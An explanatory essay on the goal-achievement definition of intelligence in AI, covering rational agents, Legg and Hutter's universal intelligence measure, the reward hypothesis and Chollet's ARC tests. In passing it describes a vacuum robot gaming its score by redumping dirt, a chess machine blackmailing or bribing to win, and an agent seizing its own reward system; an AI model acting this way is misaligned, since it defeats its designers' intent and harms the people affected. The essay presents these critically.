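# Intelligence as goal-directed optimisation: the functional definition used in AI research and what it leaves out

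## Intelligence defined by what a system achieves

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use a functional definition of intelligence, in which a system is intelligent to the extent that it achieves goals, whatever goes on inside it. This definition covers people, dogs, chess programs and robots because it refers only to a system's actions and their results. The system that acts is usually called the agent, everything that responds to its actions is called the environment, and the number used to score its performance is called the metric.

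Many people mean more by "intelligence" than success at achieving goals. Human-centred accounts include understanding, experience, social life or judgement about ends, which the functional definition treats at most as means to success. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word, but it also matters in practice. Engineers build AI systems by optimisation, searching among options for those that score higher on some metric, and a field that equates high scores with intelligence may overlook whatever the metric left out.

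### From thinking to achieving goals

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in a philosophy journal, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1950) shifted attention from inner life to behaviour by replacing the question of whether machines can think. Turing argued that it would be absurd to define "think" by common usage, because that would turn the question into an opinion poll. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

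Turing expected critics to object, as Professor Jefferson had in 1949, that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. He replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that in practice examiners find out whether a student understands something by asking questions. He did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought researchers could answer his question without solving that mystery first. Functional definitions have relied on separating the two questions ever since.

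Turing's test still judged machines by comparing them with humans. A machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it would not matter for a machine that played the game well. Early descriptions of the field also used humans as the standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes two pioneers of the field. John McCarthy wanted machines to behave in ways that we would call intelligent in a human, and Marvin Minsky wanted them to do things that "would require intelligence if done by men".

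Minsky is also the source of the shortest functional formula, "the ability to solve hard problems". It appears in *The Society of Mind* (1985), on a page that Smaill reprints for students in *Fundamentals of AI*. Minsky did not want to define intelligence at all, and offered the formula as what people usually mean by the word. He imagines a critic asking whether coral animals are intelligent, since they build on a larger scale than the pyramids. Minsky answers that they are not, because no individual animal works anything out; each exploits a procedure that evolution built into it. The critic then asks whether evolution is intelligent. Minsky says no, because people also use the word for swiftness and efficiency, and evolution is very slow. His replies consider who solved the problem and how long it took, as well as the result, so he uses the formula in a less purely functional way than its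 wording suggests.

McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence by goals rather than by resemblance to humans. He called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and said that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The word "computational" presumably excludes success that comes from physical strength or wealth. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether the doer is "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism". He also called Turing's test one-sided, because a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but an intelligent machine might know too little about people to pass. He wrote that there was not yet a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence, because nobody could say in general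 which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

### The rational agent

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gave the idea its standard form. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in its first edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995) described an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. An ideal rational agent takes whatever action it can expect to do best on a metric called its performance measure, given what it has perceived, what it already knows and which actions are open to it.

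The word "expect" matters because a rational action can still turn out badly. Russell and Norvig imagine someone who crosses an empty Paris street to greet a friend and is killed by a door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was rational because nothing the person could perceive gave warning of the door. An agent with radar that could detect falling doors would have been more successful, but no more rational. An agent that steps into a busy road without looking is irrational under this definition, because looking first would have improved its prospects.

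Outside observers decide what counts as doing well. Russell and Norvig considered asking the agent how satisfied it was, but rejected the idea because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. The definition does not require the agent to know about the standard by which it is judged.

The idea is much older than computers. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces it from Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means, not ends, through Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in the seventeenth century that people should maximise the expected value of outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later showed that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions behaves as if it maximises expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome. Some early AI researchers tried to emulate human cognition instead, but the rational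 approach prevailed. It probably helped that neighbouring fields already worked in the same way, with control theorists minimising cost functions, statisticians minimising expected loss, and economists maximising utility or welfare. Russell calls the resulting practice, in which people supply the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it, the standard model of AI.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

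In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered about 70 definitions, 18 of them from AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some objective, and it depends on adapting to different objectives and environments. They combined these into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

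The convergence is real but weaker than it looks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the longer paper that develops the definition, Legg and Hutter derived it from ten psychologists' definitions that they had grouped together because these seemed to share a perspective. Where other definitions mention reasoning or the comprehension of complex ideas, Legg and Hutter treat those capacities as causes of success, and intelligence as the effect. Someone who thinks understanding is part of intelligence would not accept this.

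Their framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. The agent responds with an action, and the environment then sends a new observation and reward. Repeating this produces a history, written o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂..., where o stands for an observation, r for a reward and a for an action. Formally, an agent is any rule that uses the history so far to give a probability for each possible next action. The rule could be a learning program, a fixed formula or a person pushing buttons. The framework uses rewards instead of instructions because many agents could not understand instructions, which is also why a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick.

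Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before they settle whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment.

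With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The best policy is to guess 1 for ever, which wins half the rounds. Biased coins change this. Suppose that each coin lands heads 80% of the time:

| Guess | Average winnings per round, fair coins | Average winnings per round, coins that land heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 cents | 4 cents |
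| 1 | 50 cents | 32 cents |
| 2 | 25 cents | 64 cents |

An agent that counts the heads will eventually notice the bias, switch to guessing 2, and from then on score twice as much as one that keeps guessing 1. Guessing 2 is better whenever each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time. With fair coins, however, the learner and a program that can only guess 1 can get the same score. Because a single environment may not distinguish them, the definition refers to a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results across all computable environments into one number, which they call universal intelligence.

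### Why researchers wanted such a definition

The definition's main attraction was its generality, since the agent-environment loop assumes no particular body, senses or language. Modern IQ scores place a person relative to other people. They suit machines badly because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the whole population of machines changes as technology advances. Some human test items are also unsuitable. Mental arithmetic and memory for digits once looked like marks of intelligence, but they are trivial for any computer. Animal researchers had already faced a similar difficulty. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so tests designed around human senses can underrate them.

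The functional definition also appealed because it made intelligence measurable without settling the dispute about consciousness. *What is Intelligence?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, favours Legg and Hutter's formula because it ties intelligence to performance that outsiders can measure, whether the system achieves it through consciousness, brute-force calculation or some other means. For example, people who disagree about whether a chess program understands chess can still agree about how often it wins.

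Legg and Hutter also argue for including goals in the definition. They concede that an agent without any objective could perhaps be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical effect. This is a good reason for engineers and testers to adopt the definition, but a weaker reason to think it captures everything "intelligence" means, since a property can exist even if no test detects it.

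Similar wording appears in law. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", works out how to turn its inputs into outputs such as predictions or decisions. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act uses the same phrase.

### Intended goal, metric and pursued goal

The word "goal" in these definitions can refer to three different things, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. The intended goal is the outcome the designer had in mind. The metric is the number used to score the system. The pursued goal is whatever the system's behaviour is organised to bring about.

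A robot vacuum cleaner can maximise its metric without achieving its designer's goal. The designer wants a clean floor and scores the robot by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. A later edition of the textbook chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, points out that a rational agent can maximise this score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again. A better metric would award a point for every clean square at every moment. But this metric can give the same average score to a cleaner that does a mediocre job all day and one that works energetically and takes long breaks, and the designer may well prefer one to the other.

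The goal an agent pursues can also differ from the metric used to score it. Russell and Norvig note that an agent can score well without representing what it is scored on, as when a calculator computes square roots accurately with no information about accuracy. They also describe the dung beetle, which plugs the entrance of its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution favoured beetles whose eggs survived, and this produced a routine that usually protects eggs.

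Legg and Hutter's framework removes these gaps by stipulating that the agent's goal is to maximise reward and that the environment determines what earns reward. This is harmless for setting up a test, but the claim that a particular trained system aims to maximise reward is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

The functional definition raises two questions. The first is whether it omits anything that belongs to intelligence, such as understanding or the judgement of which goals are worth having. The second is whether a system that scores highly can be misaligned, meaning that what it does or pursues conflicts with what the people affected value. Someone could think the definition complete and still fear the systems that meet it. Russell and Norvig come close to that position in the fourth edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They imagine a chess machine that can reason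 beyond the board and so blackmails its opponent, or bribes the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time. They do not call the machine stupid; its conduct follows logically from making victory its only objective. They object that such machines pursue their own objectives when "we want them to pursue our objectives".

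## The universal intelligence measure and its assumptions

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is the most exact version of the functional definition, a formula that gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1. Because the formula is exact, its assumptions are easy to find. It gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones, and it treats every goal as a stream of rewards that can be added up. Critics have challenged both assumptions, and Hutter himself made one of the most damaging criticisms.

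The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all computable environments μ

Here π stands for the agent, μ for an environment and Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) for the agent's universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.

### Reward, complexity and weight

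Defining V requires a rule for comparing early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another averages 0.2 over 80 rounds of exploring, then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Reinforcement learning researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by some factor below 1 for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds away counts as about 0.42, and the agent in effect plans about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want a fixed horizon in a universal measure, since some task will always need a longer one. They admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. V is then the expected total, and each environment sets its own balance between early and late rewards.

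The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate, in the sense that a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward from the history so far. This includes environments with chance events, because a program that cannot predict a coin toss can still calculate the odds. Legg and Hutter argue that this restriction excludes little, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense. Infinitely many environments remain, however, and equal weights would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others.

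Legg and Hutter chose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024.

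Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty, since a very complex environment could still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because they want to reward agents for guessing correctly how the world works, though a sound guess can still end badly. In their example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. An intelligent player soon answers yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive. Across all environments the intelligent player should still do better, because a game with a hidden exception takes a longer program to describe than the same game without one, and so carries less weight.

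### How the formula ranks agents

Legg and Hutter applied the measure to agents simple enough to reason about. They ranked an agent that acts at random lowest, at least among agents that are not trying to fail. It collects some reward because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it exploits no patterns. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. It plays chess superbly, but chess has a small weight in the measure because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns in other environments.

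A basic learner scores higher than both. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and how much reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that has brought the best reward after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. This lets it exploit some regularity in many environments. It still fails in an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, because the table doesn't record the previous action. A learner with a longer memory succeeds there, but does badly on a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward and climbing brings none until the ride down, which brings sixteen times as much as resting. A learner that also looks two steps ahead will climb. Each improvement raises the score, so the measure ranks these learners in the order most people would expect.

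AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, scores highest on the measure. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its history and gives each a probability based on the simplicity weighting and the evidence. It then searches through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. AIXI's search would also be infeasible in practice. Legg and Hutter accept that their measure can't be computed and compare it to the mathematical definition of randomness, since no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random.

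AIXI's position at the top is not independent evidence that the measure is right, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. The comparisons among simple agents are better evidence, but they are informal and become hard to make for more sophisticated agents. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. They suggest that people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

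### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while another needs pages of rules. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore defined relative to a reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer that runs the programs.

A toy case with only three environments, A, B and C, shows the effect. A specialist gets the full reward of 1 in C and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist gets 0.5 in each. A, B and C take 3, 5 and 10 bits to describe on one reference machine, and 5, 7 and 2 bits on another.

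| | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0.125 (3 bits) | 0.031 (5 bits) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Environment B | 0.031 (5 bits) | 0.008 (7 bits) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Environment C | 0.001 (10 bits) | 0.25 (2 bits) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total score on machine 1 | | | 0.001 | 0.079 |
| Total score on machine 2 | | | 0.25 | 0.145 |

With both agents unchanged, the generalist scores about 80 times as much as the specialist on machine 1 and a little over half as much on machine 2.

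The choice of machine can affect universal intelligence scores, though mathematicians often treat it as harmless. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines can change the complexity of anything by at most a constant. In the toy case no length changes by more than 8 bits, which would hardly matter for a description a million bits long. But universal intelligence puts most of its weight on short programs, and a difference of 8 bits changes a weight by a factor of 256. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

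Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be as large as the scale allows. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it sees any evidence, and AIXI's prior comes from its reference machine. Leike and Hutter take any behaviour that a program could produce, such as doing nothing for ever, and construct a reference machine on which a short program describes a particular environment. As long as the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour, this environment is indistinguishable from what the agent would otherwise expect. After the first departure, the environment gives zero reward for ever. They call the resulting prior dogmatic.

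An AIXI with such a prior cannot discover that the threat is empty, because while it complies, everything it observes is equally likely with or without the threat. It complies whenever it expects compliance to bring more reward than a set threshold, which can be as low as one likes. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent gives the threat a probability of about 99%. Disobedience could bring a reward of at most 1 in the remaining 1% of cases, so its expected reward is slightly less than 0.01.

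On an ordinary reference machine, this version of AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI can score low if they leave it unchanged and change the machine used to score it. They give nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes an agent for ever if it takes AIXI's first action and rewards it if it takes any other. AIXI then scores close to 0, while other agents score close to 1. With a suitable machine, any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a machine.

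These machines are contrived, so one might allow only natural ones. Leike and Hutter discuss Müller's attempt to find a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another. He found that none exists. Another idea is to require a short translation to and from some agreed machine. This leaves open which machine to agree on, and it may not exclude many contrived ones. With a threshold of 0.001, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs by adding only 10 bits to each. The number of bits added in the other direction depends partly on how long the enforced behaviour takes to describe, and a behaviour such as "do nothing" has a short description.

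### The case for weighting by simplicity

There are still good arguments for the weighting. With infinitely many environments, any measure that adds up results needs unequal weights, and the alternatives look worse. Experts picking the tasks would bring in their own culture and views about which abilities matter, whereas every known model of computation has the same expressive power. Occam's razor is also widely accepted as part of rational thought, so a measure of intelligence should arguably reward its use.

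The simplicity weighting also works well for prediction. An agent that only predicts a computable sequence makes a limited number of mistakes, and a different reference machine changes that limit only by a constant. Problems arise when an agent has to act, because it isn't shown the right answer after each choice as a predictor is. It sees only the consequences of what it did and may never try the option that would have corrected it. Leike and Hutter attribute their results to this lack of exploration.

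Their proofs do not quite refute Legg and Hutter's expectation about simple reference machines, but nobody has shown that it is true. Legg and Hutter suggested defining a machine's simplicity by its number of internal states and symbols. It seems that the measure agrees with common sense for ordinary agents on ordinary machines, and that this agreement depends partly on the choice of reference machine, which is not determined mathematically.

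The same choice matters for the no-free-lunch objection. David Wolpert's theorem states, roughly, that if all possible problems count equally, no method beats any other on average, because success on some problems is offset by failure on others. Critics such as Edmonds took this to mean that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply because their measure does not count all environments equally. They are right, but unequal weights do not guarantee that some agents will outperform others. For an agent with a fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter constructed an "indifference prior" using a machine that combines the agent's actions with every possible scrambling code in equal measure, so that every behaviour has the same expected reward.

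### Whether every goal is a sum of rewards

V is based on the assumption that success at a goal is a total of rewards, and a better choice of weights would not change that. The computer scientist Richard Sutton turned this assumption into a general claim, the reward hypothesis. It holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If this is true, then on McCarthy's goal-based definition of intelligence, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

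In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose a related but separate idea, that the abilities people associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill, can all be understood as means of maximising reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff about the location so that others do not steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would benefit from understanding conversation, so that it could anticipate mess, and from persuading children to make less of it.

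Silver and colleagues claim that a simple reward, not designed around perception or language, would produce these abilities in a sufficiently rich environment. The claim would be trivial if the reward could be designed to produce them, because any behaviour can be produced that way. The researchers imagine an agent that receives one point for each round pebble it collects. It might learn about tides, recruit people to help, invent tools and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation. Their real example is AlphaZero, a program that received no reward in the game of Go until it won or lost. It developed openings, tactics and a sense of when to play safe. Earlier researchers had tried to engineer these separately and had struggled to combine them.

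This account explains why abilities exist and why they fit together, which a list of separate skills does not. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a learner would acquire these abilities in a realistic amount of time, but the account does not guarantee it. The account also does not depend on the reward hypothesis, because rewards could be enough to produce every ability even if they could not express every goal.

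Whether rewards can express every goal depends on what counts as a goal, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a history of observations and actions, or a gamble over several histories. They prove that a reward function can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

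| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, one prefers one of them or is indifferent | Declining to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | Anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into two others does not change their order | Maximising output under a cap on expected pollution |
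| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Accepting no risk of death, however small, to save time |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Placing the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Wanting the second action to differ from the first |

The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility. They already guarantee a reward of sorts, because one can define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the whole history. Calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth axiom makes a Markov reward possible, meaning one that depends only on the latest step. The value of a history is then the reward for its first step plus a discount factor times the value of the rest.

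Ordinary rules can violate independence, even though it looks harmless. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example, adapted here to a factory. The owner wants as much output as possible with expected pollution of at most 10 units. Plan A gives 5 units of output and 10 of pollution. Plan B gives 9 and 16, which exceeds the limit, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose the owner tosses a coin before starting either plan, and on tails runs the factory at a minimum instead, for 1 unit of output and no pollution. Plan A then averages 3 units of output and 5 of pollution, and plan B averages 5 and 8. Both stay within the limit and B produces more, so the owner now prefers B. No reward function reproduces both choices, although the owner's rule is clear and easy to apply.

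### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for concrete tasks that Markov rewards cannot express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who knows which behaviours she would accept and wants a reward function that makes exactly those behaviours optimal for a learner, Bob. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable. No Markov reward makes these four behaviours better than all the others.

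A smaller case shows why. Suppose Bob alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and Alice wants him to press a different colour in each, either red then green or green then red. A Markov reward assigns a fixed amount to each button in each room. The two acceptable behaviours together press each of the four buttons once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, red-red and green-green, so both pairs have the same combined reward. If both acceptable behaviours get the highest possible reward, the unacceptable ones must get it too.

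Tasks that no reward function can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible ones in nearly every setting they tried. They also wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. Their results also bear on success across many environments, because a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who does not know where a system will operate may therefore be unable to write a correct reward for it.

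Universal intelligence can handle the button example, however, because Legg and Hutter allow rewards to depend on the whole history, including which button Bob pressed last. One of their own environments rewards the agent only when it changes its action. Their formula does not require the fifth axiom, but it does require the other four, because it represents success at any goal by one number and averages that number over chance outcomes.

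### Values that people will not put on one scale

People have several goals at once and do not always accept an exchange rate between them. Silver and colleagues said that a scalar reward, which is a single number, can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations miss some reasonable choices. They argue that an agent should instead receive a list of rewards, one for each objective.

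For example, suppose an automated taxi can follow one of three policies. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, the second scores 4 for each, and the third scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort. With equal weights, their weighted averages are 5, 4 and 5. Shifting the weights towards speed or comfort raises one of the extreme policies above 5, while the second policy stays at 4. No choice of weights selects the second policy, although many passengers would. Ranking the policies by the lower of their two scores would select it, and that is also a single number. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, but less clearly against scalars in general.

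Strict priorities are harder to represent on a single scale. Someone might want the taxi to put safety first and consider speed only when two routes are equally safe. This breaks the continuity axiom, which requires that a faster journey justify some probability of a crash, however small. Defenders of a single scale can reply that people do not live by such priorities, since anyone who takes a taxi to the airport accepts a slight risk of death for convenience. This reply seems right about safety, but it does not extend easily to everything. Some people say they would not betray a friend for any sum, and it is not obvious that a larger offer would change their minds.

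Completeness rules out the possibility that two options have no ranking at all, which is different from indifference. A judge who was indifferent between a just sentence and a merciful one would choose the merciful one if it also saved the court an hour, but a judge who found them incomparable might remain just as torn. A reward function has to give the two sentences either equal or unequal numbers, and neither describes the second judge. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that rewards can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability, the lack of a common unit of value.

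In practice, a designer who must write a single reward will either fix how much such values count against other goals or leave them out. Vamplew and colleagues object to leaving that decision to the designer, because people disagree about ethics, their priorities change, and the engineers who build a system are usually not the people it affects. If the system keeps its objectives separate, other people can inspect the trade-offs and revise them. For example, if a parrot flew into a factory whose controller had never weighed an animal's safety against production, the controller could detect that the trade-off was unfamiliar and refer the decision to a person.

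A controller with a list of rewards still has to choose. If the parrot flies into the machinery before anyone answers, the controller needs some rule for combining its objectives. Bowling and colleagues point out that lists can express more than scalars only by breaking at least one of the axioms. This is a defect only if the axioms describe rationality rather than just a convenient kind of goal. The case that rationality requires completeness, at least, is weak, since it is hard to see what mistake the torn judge has made.

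This objection is weaker against universal intelligence as a measure of ability than against the idea that a designer can turn a goal into a reward without losing anything. An agent that could maximise any computable reward would probably also be very good at serving goals that no reward captures, if someone could explain those goals to it.

### Where the reward comes from

In the formal framework, the environment sends the agent its reward, but nature provides no such signal. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, admit that reward is strictly "an interpretation of the state of the environment". Nothing in the universe itself defines what is good or bad for a particular agent. Humans have a built-in interpretation, such as the pain they feel when they touch a hot stove.

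Legg and Hutter reject making reward part of the agent because an agent with complete control over its own reward would make the framework meaningless. The perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward for ever, which they compare to people taking drugs that act on pleasure and pain. They say the most accurate model would consist of an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment and issues rewards. For convenience, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

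Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that this definition takes for granted much of what needs explaining. States of the world are favourable only relative to goals, so the definition applies only once somebody has fixed the goals. It also assumes a clear boundary between agent and environment. In their view, general intelligence begins earlier, with the process that forms this boundary and identifies problems worth solving. Legg and Hutter could fairly answer that nobody can score performance without first deciding what counts as success, but they would then be conceding that their measure does not cover the choice of goals.

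The measure treats the goal system, which issues the agent's reward, as part of the environment. In a real machine, the goal system is a physical device or software that the agent may be able to reach. The formula covers all computable environments, and in some of them a certain series of actions gives the agent control of the goal system. An agent that finds this series can collect the maximum reward there, which raises its universal intelligence exactly as much as doing the task that the reward was meant to check.

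## Separating intelligence from practice, resources and power

A high score can come from things other than intelligence. A student who has already seen the exam paper will outscore an equally bright one who hasn't, and a mediocre chess player using a computer will beat a good player who isn't. Training data, computing power, tools and social position all help people and machines achieve goals, and if we define intelligence by achievement alone, we count all of these advantages as intelligence. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure achievement relative to what a system started with or used up.

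Most of these corrections depend on knowing what goes on inside a system or how it came to be that way, both of which the functional definition leaves out.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet gave the best-known answer in 2019, when he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He objected to judging machines by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games, because skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded, says developers with unlimited training data can "buy" levels of skill for a system.

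His definition takes account of three things besides the skill itself. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts on a task, whether evolution, a programmer or earlier training put it there. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test problems differ from anything in that experience. Chollet measured these using the lengths of shortest programs, the same mathematics that universal intelligence relies on. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

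generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems both reach 80% on a family of puzzles, one after 20 examples and the other after 20 million. Their performance is the same, but Chollet's definition rates the first as much more intelligent if both began with the same knowledge. It needed far less experience, and it probably also faced greater generalisation difficulty, since a test puzzle is more likely to resemble one of 20 million examples than one of 20.

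The condition about prior knowledge matters because a difference in prior knowledge can reverse the ranking. In invented units, suppose both systems start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge, and the examples supply 1 unit to the quick learner and 999 to the slow one. If the generalisation difficulty is 1 for both, the quick learner scores 1/2 and the slow one 1/1,000. If the quick learner's developers had already trained it on similar puzzles, so that it started with 1,999 units, its score would drop to 1/2,000, half that of the slow learner. An examiner who saw only the 20 examples and the 80% could not tell these cases apart, and the developers of the largest AI models do not publish everything they train on.

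### Whether resource limits belong in the definition

In 1995, the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". An agent in that position has to act before it is sure and before it has had time to work out the best answer. By this definition, AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's ranking, is an odd model of intelligence because it has unlimited computing power.

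Legg and Hutter replied that adding resource limits to the definition is either superfluous or wrong. If limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, every agent already faces it and the definition need not mention it. If it is avoidable, perhaps because someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain. They regarded efficiency as an important aim for engineers, but as a quantity separate from intelligence.

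The rat example is persuasive about brain size and computing power, but less so about practice. Most people would call a student who mastered algebra in a week brighter than one who took three years to reach the same standard. Legg and Hutter's definition partly accounts for this, because a slow learner collects less reward while it is learning. The definition also covers all computable environments, and practising one kind of puzzle 20 million times does little for an agent's results in the others. But a practical test has to use a limited sample of tasks, and developers can prepare for those.

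Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, treats the length of a system's full description as the resource, and divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs the system can produce by that length. A table of single-digit multiplications needs about 700 bits to store 100 answers, which gives a ratio of about 0.01. Extending the table to 100 rows and 100 columns lowers the ratio to about 0.0002. A general procedure for multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its ratio grows without limit. Choi concludes that the procedure knows multiplication and the table only memorises it, even though both could give identical answers throughout a finite test. This approach differs greatly from the functional definition, because one has to look inside the two systems to tell them apart.

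### How the ARC-AGI tests have fared

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules need only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that every puzzle is different so that memorised answers are no use. The design was meant to keep priors and experience small for everyone, so that testers could compare learning efficiency without calculating it.

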